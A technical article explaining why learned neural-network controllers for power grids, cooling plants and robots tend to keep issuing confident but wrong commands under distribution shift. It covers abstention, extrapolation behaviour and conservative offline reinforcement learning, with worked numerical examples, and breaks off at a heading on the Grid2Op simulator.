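# Why learned controllers fail by confident wrong action rather than by going silent

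## What it means for a controller to act wrongly or to go silent

A learned controller is a neural network that turns measurements of a physical system into commands for it. Engineers have built them for power grids, the cooling plants of large buildings, cars, and aircraft on the ground. They do the work of a thermostat, hand-written rules or a human operator. They are appealing because a network can learn from data or simulation to handle more variables at once than a designer could write rules for.

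A conventional component often fails by stopping, as when a relay no longer responds or a pump stands still. A learned controller in conditions unlike those of its training usually keeps issuing commands, and those commands may do harm. This description combines the claims that the controller keeps acting, that its action is wrong, and that its own signals don't indicate uncertainty. Each claim can be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

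### From measurement to command

The controller runs in a loop. At each time step, sensors measure the state of the physical system, a rule called the policy picks an action, and the system moves to a new state. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard notation, in which π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s. When the sensors measure only part of the state, the policy has to work from an observation o instead.

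In reinforcement learning the policy is a network, and nobody tells it which action is correct. A designer writes a reward, a number that follows each step: positive, say, while every power line stays within its limit, and strongly negative for a blackout. The quantity to maximise is the expected return, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

γ is a number just below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps later counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. Training starts with a network whose actions are close to random. The network runs, usually in a simulator, and the training algorithm adjusts its weights to make actions with better-than-expected returns more probable. After many rounds, the engineers typically freeze the weights and install the network.

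A policy that chooses from a fixed list of actions normally ends in a softmax, which gives it no way to return no answer. The network computes a score zᵢ for each action i, and the probability of that action is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all the actions. These probabilities add up to one whatever the scores are. For example, if the scores for opening a switch, moving generation from one plant to another, and leaving things alone are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of −98, −99 and −100 give exactly the same probabilities, because only the differences between scores matter. So even if uniformly low scores meant that every option was bad, the softmax would remove that information before the choice.

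Continuous commands, such as valve positions and temperature setpoints, are also always issued, because the last layer of the network always outputs a number. Designers commonly restrict that number to the permitted range, perhaps 6 to 12 °C for chilled water, so every command looks valid and an alarm for out-of-range commands never sounds.

Many control problems include "do nothing" among the actions, but it is just another entry in the softmax, and its score comes from the same training as the others. In an unfamiliar state, the policy will pick it only if the weights happen to give it a high score. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, by Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues, describes the same design habit in classifiers, the networks that sort inputs into categories, and says that practitioners build them "to always output a prediction". A standard policy always returns an action unless there is a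 numerical fault or the computer crashes. To make silence possible, designers must train an output for that purpose or add a separate component that can block the policy.

### Halting, omitting and sending the wrong thing

In computer science, the most convenient way for a component to fail is called fail-stop. Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, defined a fail-stop processor as one that halts automatically on any internal failure, before the effects of the failure become visible. Schneider (1984), in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, then split the idea into three properties: the processor halts instead of passing on an erroneous result, any other processor can detect that it has halted, and part of its storage survives for others to read so that they can take over its task. The second property is easy to overlook, but without it the rest of the system has to infer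 a halt from missing messages, and Schneider warned that time limits on messages can mislead unless the clocks agree.

Fail-stop is an ideal, and Schneider noted that most real processors do not even approximate it well. He designed a system that behaves as fail-stop for up to k faults. It has k + 1 processors running the same program, and 2k + 1 storage processes, each on a separate processor, keeping copies of the results. If the k + 1 processors ask to store different results, the storage processes order a halt and set a flag that any processor can read. Handling one fault therefore requires two processors running the program and three copies of the storage.

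In a learned controller, this arrangement would catch a broken chip but not a network that computes a harmful command correctly, because two healthy copies of one network, fed the same measurements, produce the same command. The weights are intact and the arithmetic is right, so there is no hardware failure to detect. The fault is a mismatch between what the training covered and the conditions the controller now faces.

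An omission failure is milder than a halt because the component gives no response to some input but may respond to the next. The most severe kind is arbitrary failure, in which a component may do anything. It is usually called Byzantine failure, after *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). The paper represents a failed component as a traitorous general who sends "attack" to one colleague and "retreat" to another. If messages carry no unforgeable signature, the loyal generals can agree on a plan only when they make up more than two-thirds of the total, so tolerating one traitor takes four generals in total.

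A traitorous commander may also send no order. Lamport and his colleagues made "retreat" the default in that case, because the lieutenants must obey some order. Control engineers face the same choice whenever they let a controller fall silent. They have to decide in advance what happens when no command arrives, such as holding the last setting or leaving the grid as it is, and that default will have physical consequences of its own.

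The failure at issue in learned control falls between these types. The controller responds on time, in the right format, within the permitted range, and consistently to every recipient, but the content of its response is harmful. "Wrong-action failure" is a fair name for this. "Byzantine" formally includes the case but suggests erratic behaviour that is usually absent. Zoppi and colleagues propose converting content failures into omissions, since the surrounding system can prepare for a missing answer more easily than for a plausible wrong one. They add that this suits railway signalling, where repeated silence from a component already leads to a safe stop, better than aerospace, where stopping is not an option.

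### When conditions differ from training

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in deployment and those in training, and the inputs that result from it are out-of-distribution. Wibowo and colleagues locate the possible sources by factoring one turn of the loop into its parts:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

Each factor can change. The starting state can differ, as when a controller takes over a grid with a line already out of service. The sensors can map the same state to a different reading. The policy's implementation can alter its choices, for example if engineers round the weights to fit a cheaper chip. The dynamics can change, as when a heat exchanger fouls and removes less heat at the same valve opening. The reward can change if a new electricity tariff makes a cheap action expensive. A policy that withstands one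 of these changes may fail under another. None of the studies that Wibowo and colleagues mapped tested a change in the sensors or the implementation.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of shift in ordinary prediction, where x is the input and y the correct answer. Under covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not, as when a vision model trained on daytime images runs at night, or when one software module reports a temperature in Fahrenheit and another reads it as Celsius. Under label shift, p(y) changes, but each answer still goes with the same kind of input. Under concept shift, p(x) stays the same but p(y | x) changes, so familiar-looking inputs now have different correct answers. For reinforcement learning, the paper uses a related division between sensory shifts, which alter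 the observation, and semantic shifts, which alter how the environment responds, such as a change in tyre grip.

False inputs that look familiar are hard for any warning system to detect, as an example from Wibowo and colleagues shows. An agent starts on the left of a room with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the true side. Then the probability of starting on the left changes to 0.3 and, at the same time, the camera image is mirrored. The camera still shows "left" 70% of the time, so the observations have the same distribution as before, although every one of them is now false. No test on those observations alone can reveal the change. Evidence appears only when the agent moves and the picture moves the wrong way.

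Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the system itself, like the exact strength of the next gust at a wind farm, and more data cannot reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as how a grid behaves with two lines out that no simulation ever removed together, and would shrink with more data. Handing over control can help with epistemic uncertainty because a human operator or a simpler controller may well have information about the unusual grid that the network's training left out, but neither can predict the gust.

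### Three senses of "confident"

The phrase "confidently wrong" can mean at least three things in a controller, and they need not go together.

Confidence can mean that the policy puts a high probability on the action it takes. This is the easiest measure to obtain, but perhaps also the easiest to misread, because training adjusts the probability to raise the return, not to match the chance that the action is safe. A policy may give two equally good actions a probability of 0.5 each even when it has no uncertainty about either. It may put 0.99 on hard braking when a collision is unavoidable, because braking is still the best action available. A policy that outputs a single number instead of a distribution over actions has no such probability.

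Confidence can also mean a high value estimate. Many training methods use a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected return from a state or an action. In the braking case, a good critic would give a low estimate even though the action probability stays near one. It is more dangerous when the critic predicts a high return in a state where the policy is about to do damage. The critic also has limited training data, so a shift that misleads the policy may mislead the critic too.

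The third meaning is the absence of any warning, whether an alarm, a request for help or a handover. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) uses "silent failure" partly in this sense, for a system that acts with high apparent confidence on a wrong picture of the world. In the older vocabulary, a silent component is one that sends nothing, whereas Or's systems keep acting. One of the review's examples is a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second. It needs 0.95 metres to stop, allowing for reaction time, braking and a margin, but an obstruction has cut the clearance it can rely on to 0.8 metres. The map is out of date and shows the aisle as clear. The planner proposes a shortcut, the low-level controller accepts the speed because it works from the same map, and no component raises an alarm. Barak Or heads the company STATE16 and has a commercial interest in the argument, but his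 general point that "model likelihood is not a safety certificate" seems right regardless.

Much of the research measures none of the three. Wibowo and colleagues note that the standard metrics in reinforcement learning are return and success rate. If return collapses when a line goes out, the controller's actions have become worse, which establishes harm. But return doesn't show whether the action probabilities also flattened or the critic's estimates fell, and a monitor tracking either signal could have intervened. A fall in return therefore cannot by itself show that the controller was confident.

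### When declining to act pays

Abstention means declining to act or answer, whether by doing nothing, asking for help or handing over control. Most of the theory comes from classification, where it is called selective prediction. Selective prediction pairs a model f with a selection function s, which outputs 1 to let the model's answer through and 0 to withhold it. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) gives the two standard measures. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and risk is the average loss over those cases.

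As an invented example, suppose a classifier is right on 90 inputs out of 100, and a selection function withholds 12 of its answers, 8 wrong and 4 right. Coverage is 88%, and 2 of the 88 remaining answers are wrong. The error rate falls from 10% to 2.3%, but four right answers are lost. Zoppi and colleagues therefore count right and wrong omissions separately. A system that withholds every answer makes no errors but is useless. Real networks can handle this tradeoff well when conditions stay the same. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cites a 2017 result by Geifman and El-Yaniv, who reduced an image classifier's error on ImageNet to 2% at 60% coverage, counting an error only when the right label was not among the classifier's top five guesses.

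C. K. Chow worked out where to set the threshold in 1970. Let a correct action score 1, an error score 0, and abstention score c, somewhere between them. If the chance of success is p, acting scores p on average and abstaining scores c, so the controller should act only when p exceeds c. Many papers write the rule with penalties instead, 1 for an error and c for a rejection, which makes the threshold 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through an example in which a rejection penalty of 0.2 means answering only above a probability of 0.8. The same paper points out that the rule requires knowing only which side of the threshold the probability falls on, not its exact value.

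In physical control, a bad command can be much worse than a missed opportunity, so errors need a penalty. If an error scores −L instead of 0, acting scores p − (1 − p)L on average, and the threshold for acting rises to (c + L)/(1 + L). With c = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 if errors are harmless (L = 0) and 0.95 if L = 9.

The rule is optimal when p is the true chance of success, but a deployed network supplies only a score in its place. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested such scores under shift, using toy data that the researchers sheared, rotated and displaced, and cancer images from a hospital system absent from the training data. As the shift grew, accuracy at each level of coverage fell further below what a perfect choice of cases to withhold would have given. The classifiers became, in the paper's phrase, "over-confidently wrong". The threshold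 still operated, but it no longer separated the easy cases from the hard ones.

Controllers with continuous outputs need a different score, commonly the width of an interval around the predicted value. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) argues that under shift the interval can become too wide to inform any decision, and that the system then needs an option to reject. Some statistical methods keep the expected loss below a chosen level, but distribution shift breaks their assumption that the calibration and deployment cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would leave their probabilities unchanged.

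*Learning When to Stop* (2026), which extends abstention to controllers that learn by imitating an expert, concludes from earlier theory that a guarantee against arbitrary distribution shift must either assume something about the structure of the shift or let the controller decline to act in some situations. When the controller abstains, it hands the task back to the expert. The theory therefore gives a reason to want a controller that can abstain, but it assumes that someone competent is available to take over.

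### Three lines and a storm

Classification theory usually treats c, the penalty for abstaining, as fixed. But a power grid keeps changing while its controller abstains, unlike an image that a classifier declines to label, so the consequences of abstaining depend on the grid's state.

Consider three identical power lines in parallel, each with a thermal limit of 100 MW, which together carry 240 MW. Each line carries 80 MW, so its loading (flow divided by limit) is 0.8. If the controller goes silent, the loadings stay at 0.8. If it wrongly opens one line, the other two carry 120 MW each, a loading of 1.2. Silence is the better failure here because it keeps every line within its limit. In the terms of Chow's rule, with a score of 1 for lines within their limits and 0 for an overload, abstaining already scores 1, and no command can score higher.

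Now suppose a storm removes one line before the controller acts. The two remaining lines carry 120 MW each, and silence leaves them there. The right action is to shed at least 40 MW of load, that is, to disconnect enough customers to bring the total down to 200 MW or less. Shedding only 30 MW would still leave each line at 105 MW. Abstention now scores 0, so under the simple rule any chance of success justifies acting. That rule is too generous because a wrong command can be worse than silence. Opening a second line, for example, would put all 240 MW on the last one, at 2.4 times its limit. If that outcome scores −1, the threshold for acting rises to one half.

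Going silent is therefore safe only when the present state is safe and will remain so. The network in the example is identical before and after the storm, and so is its default action. Even before the storm, the margin was thinner than a loading of 0.8 suggests, because three such lines carrying more than 200 MW in total are one outage away from an overload. The storm also shows why Schneider's second property matters. If the controller halts and an alarm alerts the operator, the operator can shed the 40 MW by hand while the lines heat up. If it halts without notice, the two lines stay at 120 MW until somebody checks the flows or a protective relay disconnects one of them, leaving the last line to carry all 240 MW.

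## Neural networks far from their training data

After the storm in the last example, the right command is to shed at least 40 MW of load. Whether a trained network issues that command depends on how it responds to measurements unlike any in its training data. Training fits the network's output where there are data and constrains it elsewhere only indirectly, through the resulting weights.

Two often-cited results about networks far from their training data seem to conflict. One is a proof that classifiers of a common type become almost certain of their answers there. The other is a set of experiments in which outputs drifted back towards a cautious average. Controllers that choose actions by comparing learned estimates of each action's value have a separate problem, because the highest estimate is often the one with the largest error.

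### Why confidence grows with distance

Many neural networks use the ReLU, a unit that passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a classifier built from these units assigns nearly 100% confidence to one answer when the input lies far enough out in almost any direction.

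As long as the same units stay on and the same units stay off, each class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The on-off patterns divide the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat boundaries, each with its own linear function. Multiplying an input x by a growing number t traces a ray of points tx. The regions are convex, so a ray cannot leave one and return to it later. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, every score is a straight line in t. Unless two classes have exactly the same slope, the gap between one score and the rest grows in proportion to t. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the top probability tends to 1.

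Suppose a network chooses between two classes, leaving the grid alone and opening a switch, and their scores at distance t along some ray are 0.8t + 1 and 0.3t + 1. The gap is 0.5t, so the probability of leaving the grid alone is 1/(1 + e^(−0.5t)). This probability rises from 0.73 at t = 2 to 0.99995 at t = 20, although the network has no data at either distance to justify the increase.

A threshold on this probability does not help. If the controller may act only when the probability exceeds 0.95, it can act once the gap exceeds 2.94, at about t = 5.9, and the probability keeps rising as t grows. The usual correction for overconfidence, which divides all scores by a constant called the temperature, does not help either. With a temperature of 10, the probability still reaches 0.99995, but at t = 200. Hein and colleagues concluded that only a change of architecture could remove the effect.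 They pointed to an older design, the radial basis function network, whose units respond only near stored training points. Far from all of those points, its scores become equal, and so do its probabilities.

To measure how far from the training data an input must be to produce high confidence, they also multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until a trained classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for networks trained on house numbers and everyday objects. They then trained the networks to give every class equal probability on noise images, including the image near each one that produced the highest confidence. This raised the factor for digits to about 3 × 10¹⁵, but it stayed at 9.9 for the network with 100 object classes.

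The theorem needs inputs without an upper bound, but pixels in a camera image have a maximum brightness. This limits how well the theorem applies to real images, though perhaps less than it seems. When the researchers cut the pixel values of the scaled-up noise images back to the permitted range, the ordinary networks still gave more than 98% of the images a confidence above 95%.

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, later found an architectural change that works. They add an "unknown" class and compute its score from the squares of the network's last internal features, with positive weights. The ordinary scores grow in proportion to t, while the new one grows in proportion to t². In the example above, an extra score of 0.05t² + 1 would overtake 0.8t + 1 at t = 16, after which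 the answer is "unknown". The proof covers only very distant inputs, so for nearer ones the method relies on training with an extra set of unfamiliar images. A controller with this output would also need a fallback for when the answer is "unknown".

### Commands that run into a limit

A controller that outputs a temperature or a valve position has no softmax, so the straight-line growth goes directly into the command. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) show this in *Exactness at Inference* with networks fitted to x² between −3 and 3. A ReLU network continues roughly along the line 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6 instead of 36. A network of GELU units, a smoother alternative to ReLU that is common in current models, returned about 1,100 at x = 200 instead of 40,000. Only the network of sigmoid units, whose outputs have a ceiling, levelled off, near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

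Straight-line extrapolation is sometimes correct. A ReLU network trained on |x| over a range that includes the corner extrapolates almost without error, because |x| is also made up of straight lines. But an engineer cannot tell from a good fit inside the training range whether the true function continues the same way outside it.

Clipping keeps the command within the same chilled-water range as before, 6 to 12 °C. If the controller's raw output is 9 − 0.5t as the weather gets hotter than in training, it commands 8 °C at t = 2 and reaches the lower limit at t = 6. At t = 20 the raw output is −1 °C, but the plant receives 6 °C. The coldest water may well be right on an extremely hot day. But if the slope had the opposite sign, perhaps because the hottest days in the training data were holidays with few people in the building, the same clipping would hold the water at 12 °C through a heat wave.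 In both cases the clipped command has stopped responding to the measurements, so the loop is still running but no longer provides feedback for that variable.

An alarm that sounds when commands are near a limit may be useless for some policies, because it would sound constantly during normal operation. In *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a controller for a simulated walking body with 80 muscles. For each muscle, the controller outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve, draws a random command from it, and clips the command to between 0 and 1. In ordinary walking, 89% of commands were within 5% of a limit, mainly because 82% of the means were themselves outside the permitted range, rather than because of the random draws.

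The cause was partly a training bonus for randomness, which the software computed before it limited the command. He and colleagues then tried a version with a smooth limit instead of clipping. The share of near-limit commands fell from 71% to 19% when they computed the bonus after applying the limit. Another policy, which drew its commands from a distribution confined to the allowed range, spent 15% of its commands near a limit and walked about as well. So whether saturation can serve as a warning depends on choices that engineers usually make for other reasons.

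The same policies cannot become less "confident" in the first sense when a state is unfamiliar, because their spread is a fixed number for each muscle, learned in training and identical in every state. Clipping makes the command look even more certain than the policy. If the mean lies three standard deviations beyond the upper limit, 99.9% of the random draws reach the plant as exactly the limit.

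Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard mean and spread, can prevent a network's output from growing without bound. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that a single such operation keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide, fully trained network bounded for every input. Without it, some training sets make the output grow without bound. Their motivating example is a robot arm that sets its voltages from camera images and meets a scene brighter than any in its training data. Because real networks have finite width, they also trained small ones, with two layers of 128 units, on a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. Beyond the training data, the plain networks' outputs continued in straight lines, while the normalised networks' outputs soon flattened out. Rashid and colleagues note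 that layer normalisation also stops confidence from reaching 1, while batch normalisation, which takes its scaling from the training data, may not.

A bounded output can still be wrong. For example, a constant command of 11 °C in all extreme weather would satisfy the bound that Ziomek and colleagues derive. They describe this bound as a worst case, and it gets looser as the training set grows.

### Drifting back to the average

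Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that in networks with high-dimensional inputs, the further an input was from the training data, the closer the output came to what they call the optimal constant solution. This is the best single answer to give without seeing the input. For a classifier, it is the frequency of each class in the training data. For a network that minimises squared error, it is the average training answer, and for one that predicts both a mean and a spread, it is the overall mean with a wide spread.

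They tested this on eight datasets. The shifts included blur and noise added to photographs, sketches in place of photographs, skin images from patients in another country, and product reviews by different customers. To measure each shift, they trained a small model to tell the new inputs from the old ones and scored how well it did. The networks' outputs moved towards the constant as that score rose, under three different training objectives and in both convolutional networks and transformers. In the networks that predicted a spread, the spread widened with the shift, whereas the walking controller's spread was fixed and could not widen.

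After training, each weight matrix responds strongly to only a few directions in its input, and the features of familiar images line up with those directions. The features of an unfamiliar image point partly elsewhere, so each layer passes on less of them and the loss accumulates. The output then depends mostly on the biases, the constants that each layer adds whatever the input. Suppose the last layer computes 0.5h + 2, where h is a feature that ranges from −10 to 10 on familiar inputs, so that the output ranges from −3 to 7. If an unfamiliar input leaves h at 0.4, the output is 2.2, close to the bias of 2. Kang and colleagues measured the shrinking features and found that the accumulated biases came close to the best constant output for the training data.

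The researchers also report exceptions. Adversarial inputs, which an attacker alters slightly to mislead the network, made the features larger instead of smaller and moved the outputs away from the constant. One kind of speckled noise had the same effect on a network that estimates age from faces. Its estimates went up, and the researchers suspect that it treated the rough texture as wrinkles. They could not fully explain which shifts lead to the constant.

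Their most useful experiment for control shows that a system can be designed so that the constant its predictions drift towards leads to a safe action. A classifier could assign an image to one of ten classes or abstain. The reward was +1 for a right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Under Chow's rule, labelling has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the label's chance of being right exceeds 80%. A network learned to predict the reward of each option, and the system chose the option with the highest prediction. The best constant prediction is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 for any label and 0 for abstaining. As noise made the images less familiar, the network's predictions drifted towards these constants and the system abstained more often, even though it had no detector for unfamiliar inputs.

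On this and three other image datasets, an ordinary classifier earned rewards similar to the reward predictor's under training conditions but much less under shift, because it never abstained. The comparison is a little unfair, since the classifier was trained without an abstain option and a threshold of 0.8 on its probabilities would have given it one. As an upper bound, the researchers also tested a thresholded classifier after correcting its probabilities with data from the shifted conditions. It did best, and the reward predictor scored much closer to it than to the ordinary classifier.

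### What this means for a controller

The two results conflict less than their titles suggest. Hein and colleagues let the size of the input grow without limit, while Kang and colleagues used shifted images that lost their familiar content but stayed within the normal pixel range. Kang and colleagues' theory also assumes inputs of length at most 1. Both patterns appear in Hein and colleagues' measurements. Their digit classifier had an average top confidence of 0.99 on digits, 0.65 on pictures of clothing and 0.46 on noise, but 1.00 on noise images that the researchers had adjusted to raise the confidence.

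Rocha and colleagues propose that networks with many inputs and with normalisation or bounded outputs drift to a constant, while networks with few inputs and an unbounded numerical output diverge. This seems a reasonable guide for numerical commands, but it is less convincing for the softmax, which they list among the things that prevent divergence. The classifiers in the theorem also end in a softmax, and its probabilities can still go to 0 and 1 even though they are bounded.

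By that guide, a cooling controller that reads thirty sensors and outputs a setpoint is closer to the case of growth, and a vehicle steering from camera images is closer to the case of drift. Grid controllers are harder to place. Engineers usually standardise each measurement by subtracting its training average and dividing by its training standard deviation. If the flow on one line averaged 80 MW in training with a standard deviation of 2 MW, then a flow of 120 MW after the storm enters the network as (120 − 80)/2 = 20. A 50% rise in flow therefore puts the input twenty standard deviations from its training average. Some training software clips such values, which limits the distance but makes extreme readings indistinguishable from moderately unusual ones.

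If the output does drift to the constant, a controller trained with squared error to imitate an operator will output the operator's average action. If the operator shed nothing in 95% of the recorded steps and 40 MW in the other 5%, that average is 2 MW. After the storm, shedding 2 MW leaves each of the two remaining lines at 119 MW, against a limit of 100, so the command is moderate and plausible but almost useless. Rocha and colleagues consider this pattern in some respects more dangerous than divergence, because a mid-range value "causes less suspicion than a visibly diverging ramp".

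A typical action is safe only if training made it so. In the abstention experiment, the researchers chose rewards that made abstaining the best constant output. *XQCfD* (2026) describes a policy network designed to return to equal probabilities for all actions away from its demonstrations, to help a robot explore during further training. Random exploration is sensible in a simulator, but a substation controller that opened switches at random in unfamiliar conditions would be worse than one that did nothing.

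All of this evidence comes from networks that make one prediction at a time. Kang and colleagues left multi-step control, including imitation and reinforcement learning, to future work. A controller's wrong command changes the next measurement, so a small shift away from the training data can grow from step to step. That growth need not follow a straight ray or end in a region of weak features.

A policy's internal signals can reveal trouble even while it keeps acting. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026) tested a robot policy that turns random noise into actions step by step. When the researchers moved objects further and further from their usual positions in ten simulated tasks, performance fell from 99.6% to 54.7%, 34.0% and finally 10.2%. The robot kept acting, mostly wrongly, but a measure of uncertainty computed from the policy's own noise-to-action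 process rose on average with each increase in the shift. Using this measure to detect bad steps would still require a threshold that separates them from good ones.

### Choosing the most overestimated action

A critic estimates the return from taking action a in state s, written Q(s, a). Some controllers choose the action with the highest Q, while others use Q to train a separate policy network. In both designs, overestimates do more damage than underestimates, because maximising Q favours actions whose return is overestimated.

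Take a grid controller that learns from an operator's records, with four possible actions in some state. The values are invented.

| Action | Share of recorded choices | True value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 62% | 10 | 10.2 |
| Move generation | 37% | 9 | 8.8 |
| Open switch A | 1% | 2 | 3 |
| Open switch B | 0% | −5 | 12 |

Three of the four estimates are close to the truth, but the controller opens switch B, the worst action available, and estimates its value as higher than that of any action it has data on. The controller is confident in the second sense, in that it predicts a high return just before the damage.

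This error doesn't require bad luck. Suppose there are 100 unrecorded actions, all with a true value of 0, and the network's errors on them average zero with a standard deviation of 5. The largest of the 100 errors is about 12.5 on average, so the best-looking unrecorded action will usually appear to beat holding, even though each estimate is unbiased. A controller with more possible actions is more likely to make this error.

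The error also spreads to earlier states. The usual method estimates an earlier state's value by adding the reward there to γ times the highest Q in the next state. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the estimate becomes 1 + 0.99 × 12 = 12.88 instead of the correct 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how repeated updates of this kind turn approximation errors into consistent overestimation. A controller that practises in a simulator can correct itself, because opening switch B there yields −5 and lowers the estimate. Offline reinforcement learning uses only a fixed set of records, so it cannot make this correction. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that accumulated errors can then drive the policy towards the actions missing from the records.

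A small experiment in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) connects this to straight-line extrapolation. The agent picks a number between −5 and 5, and the reward has two peaks, at −2 and 2. The researchers supplied data only for actions between −3 and 0 and let the agent collect no more. The value network overestimated actions outside that interval. With a weak bonus for randomness (0.1), the policy stayed narrow and settled on the peak at −2. With a slightly stronger bonus (0.15), the policy began broad, so training kept using the value network's estimates for actions with no data. Those estimates rose in a straight line, and the policy followed them away from the real rewards. Layer normalisation keeps such estimates from diverging, but Hussing and colleagues note that it does not fully solve the problem.

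### Pessimism about unfamiliar actions

The best-known remedy is conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020. It adds a penalty to the usual training error:

α × (average Q over comparison actions − average Q over recorded actions)

The comparison actions come from the current policy or from random draws. Minimising the sum lowers Q for actions the policy might choose and keeps it up for recorded actions. The weight α sets the strength of this effect, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its usual range as 1 to 10.

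If Q is a table instead of a network, and the usual error is half the squared difference from the target, the solution has a closed form. The value of each action falls by α(μ/β − 1), where μ is the action's share among the comparison actions and β its share in the records. With α = 1 and comparison actions drawn uniformly, μ is 25% for each of the four actions. The value of holding rises by 0.6 to 10.8, and that of moving generation rises to 9.1. Switch A falls by 24 to −21. Switch B never appears in the records, so β is zero and nothing stops its value from falling without limit. Holding now has the highest value, so the controller correctly chooses it.

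The penalty can also undervalue good actions that are rare in the data. Switch A was a poor action with a nearly correct estimate, and the penalty lowered its value by 24 only because the operator rarely used it. The penalty would have been just as large if switch A had been the right response to a rare emergency. *RankQ* (2026) raises a related objection, that the unbounded pessimism can produce steep drops in Q and excessively large gradients in training. Calibrated Q-learning, a later variant, limits how far the value of a potentially good action can fall.

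The right amount of pessimism varies by task, as *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) shows on nine standard datasets of simulated walking and hopping robots. Average scores were 50.4 for copying the recorded behaviour, 78.3 for conservative Q-learning, and 81.6 for implicit Q-learning, which avoids evaluating unrecorded actions. UNIQ, which estimates how well the data cover each state and becomes more cautious where coverage is poor, scored 85.2. EDAC scored highest, at 92.9, but it trains a large group of value networks and needs much more computation to run.

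In Upadhyay's tests, a fixed penalty at full strength scored 77.4 on one walking dataset and 13.7 on a hopping dataset, compared with 82.5 and 58.1 with no penalty. UNIQ also needed a penalty setting chosen for each task. Each test used a single training run, and results varied a good deal. The complete method scored 59.3 on the same hopping dataset in the single-run test, but averaged 101.6 over three runs in the main comparison. Differences of three or four points between methods therefore mean little, but the drop to 13.7 is hard to attribute to chance.

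The benchmark leaves out the hardest kind of distribution shift for a controller, a change in the system it controls. The robots run in the same simulator that produced the records, so the only shift comes from the policy departing from recorded behavior. Conservative Q-learning lowers the value of unfamiliar actions in recorded states, but after a storm the state itself is unfamiliar, and training applied no penalty there. The value network extrapolates as any other network does, and if its estimates drift to constants, they could favor the wrong action. Operators shed load mostly in emergencies, when returns are poor whatever they do, so the average value of shedding in the records is low and that of doing nothing is high. A network that fell back on those averages would rate doing nothing above shedding load in the emergency.

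### Staying where the data are dense

Another approach restricts the controller's actions instead of changing its value estimates. The designer trains a second model to estimate how common each state-action pair is in the data, and forbids any action whose estimated density is below a cutoff. Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, explains that looking one step ahead is not enough, because a common action can lead inevitably to states absent from the data. Similarly, a drone flying towards a tree can be in an ordinary state but already be unable to turn in time.

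The proposed solution, a Lyapunov density model, assigns each pair the worst density that the system will have to pass through even if it acts as well as possible from then on. With P for the density and s′ for the next state, the rule is

G(s, a) = max{ −log P(s, a), the smallest G(s′, a′) over all next actions a′ }

applied repeatedly until the values stop changing. Suppose an action has a density of 0.1, so that −log P is 2.3, but the best continuation has a density of only 0.001, or 6.9. With a cutoff density of 0.01, the limit is 4.6. A one-step check accepts the action because 2.3 is below the limit. G is 6.9, so the long-range check rejects it.

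Kang tried this on a simulated one-legged hopping robot. When the cutoff was too low, the robot exploited errors in its learned model and fell over. When it was too high, the robot stood still. With a cutoff in between, it hopped to its target. Standing still is harmless for that robot, but doing nothing on an overloaded grid leaves two lines at 120 MW. The density model is also a neural network, so its estimates get worse away from the data. Kang's guarantee still holds when there are such errors, but in a weaker form.

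A density limit controls the shift that a controller causes through its own actions, but it cannot prevent a shift that comes from outside. If a storm takes out a power line, every available action may fall below the density cutoff at once. The limit then serves as an alarm, and a fallback controller or an operator has to supply the command.

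## Grid agents under line outages and heavy load

In a simulator, researchers can disconnect a line with one command to see how a learned controller copes, a test that would be reckless on a real grid. Many use Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from RTE, the company that runs the French transmission grid. RTE launched a series of competitions for learned grid controllers in 2019 and moved them to Grid2Op in 2020. Researchers in this field call the controllers agents.

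Most studies of these agents measure how long the grid stays up and how often its lines overload. The studies rarely record any sign of an agent's uncertainty, so they are weak evidence about how confident the agents are. One exception is a competition that asked agents to raise an alarm before failing.

### How Grid2Op works

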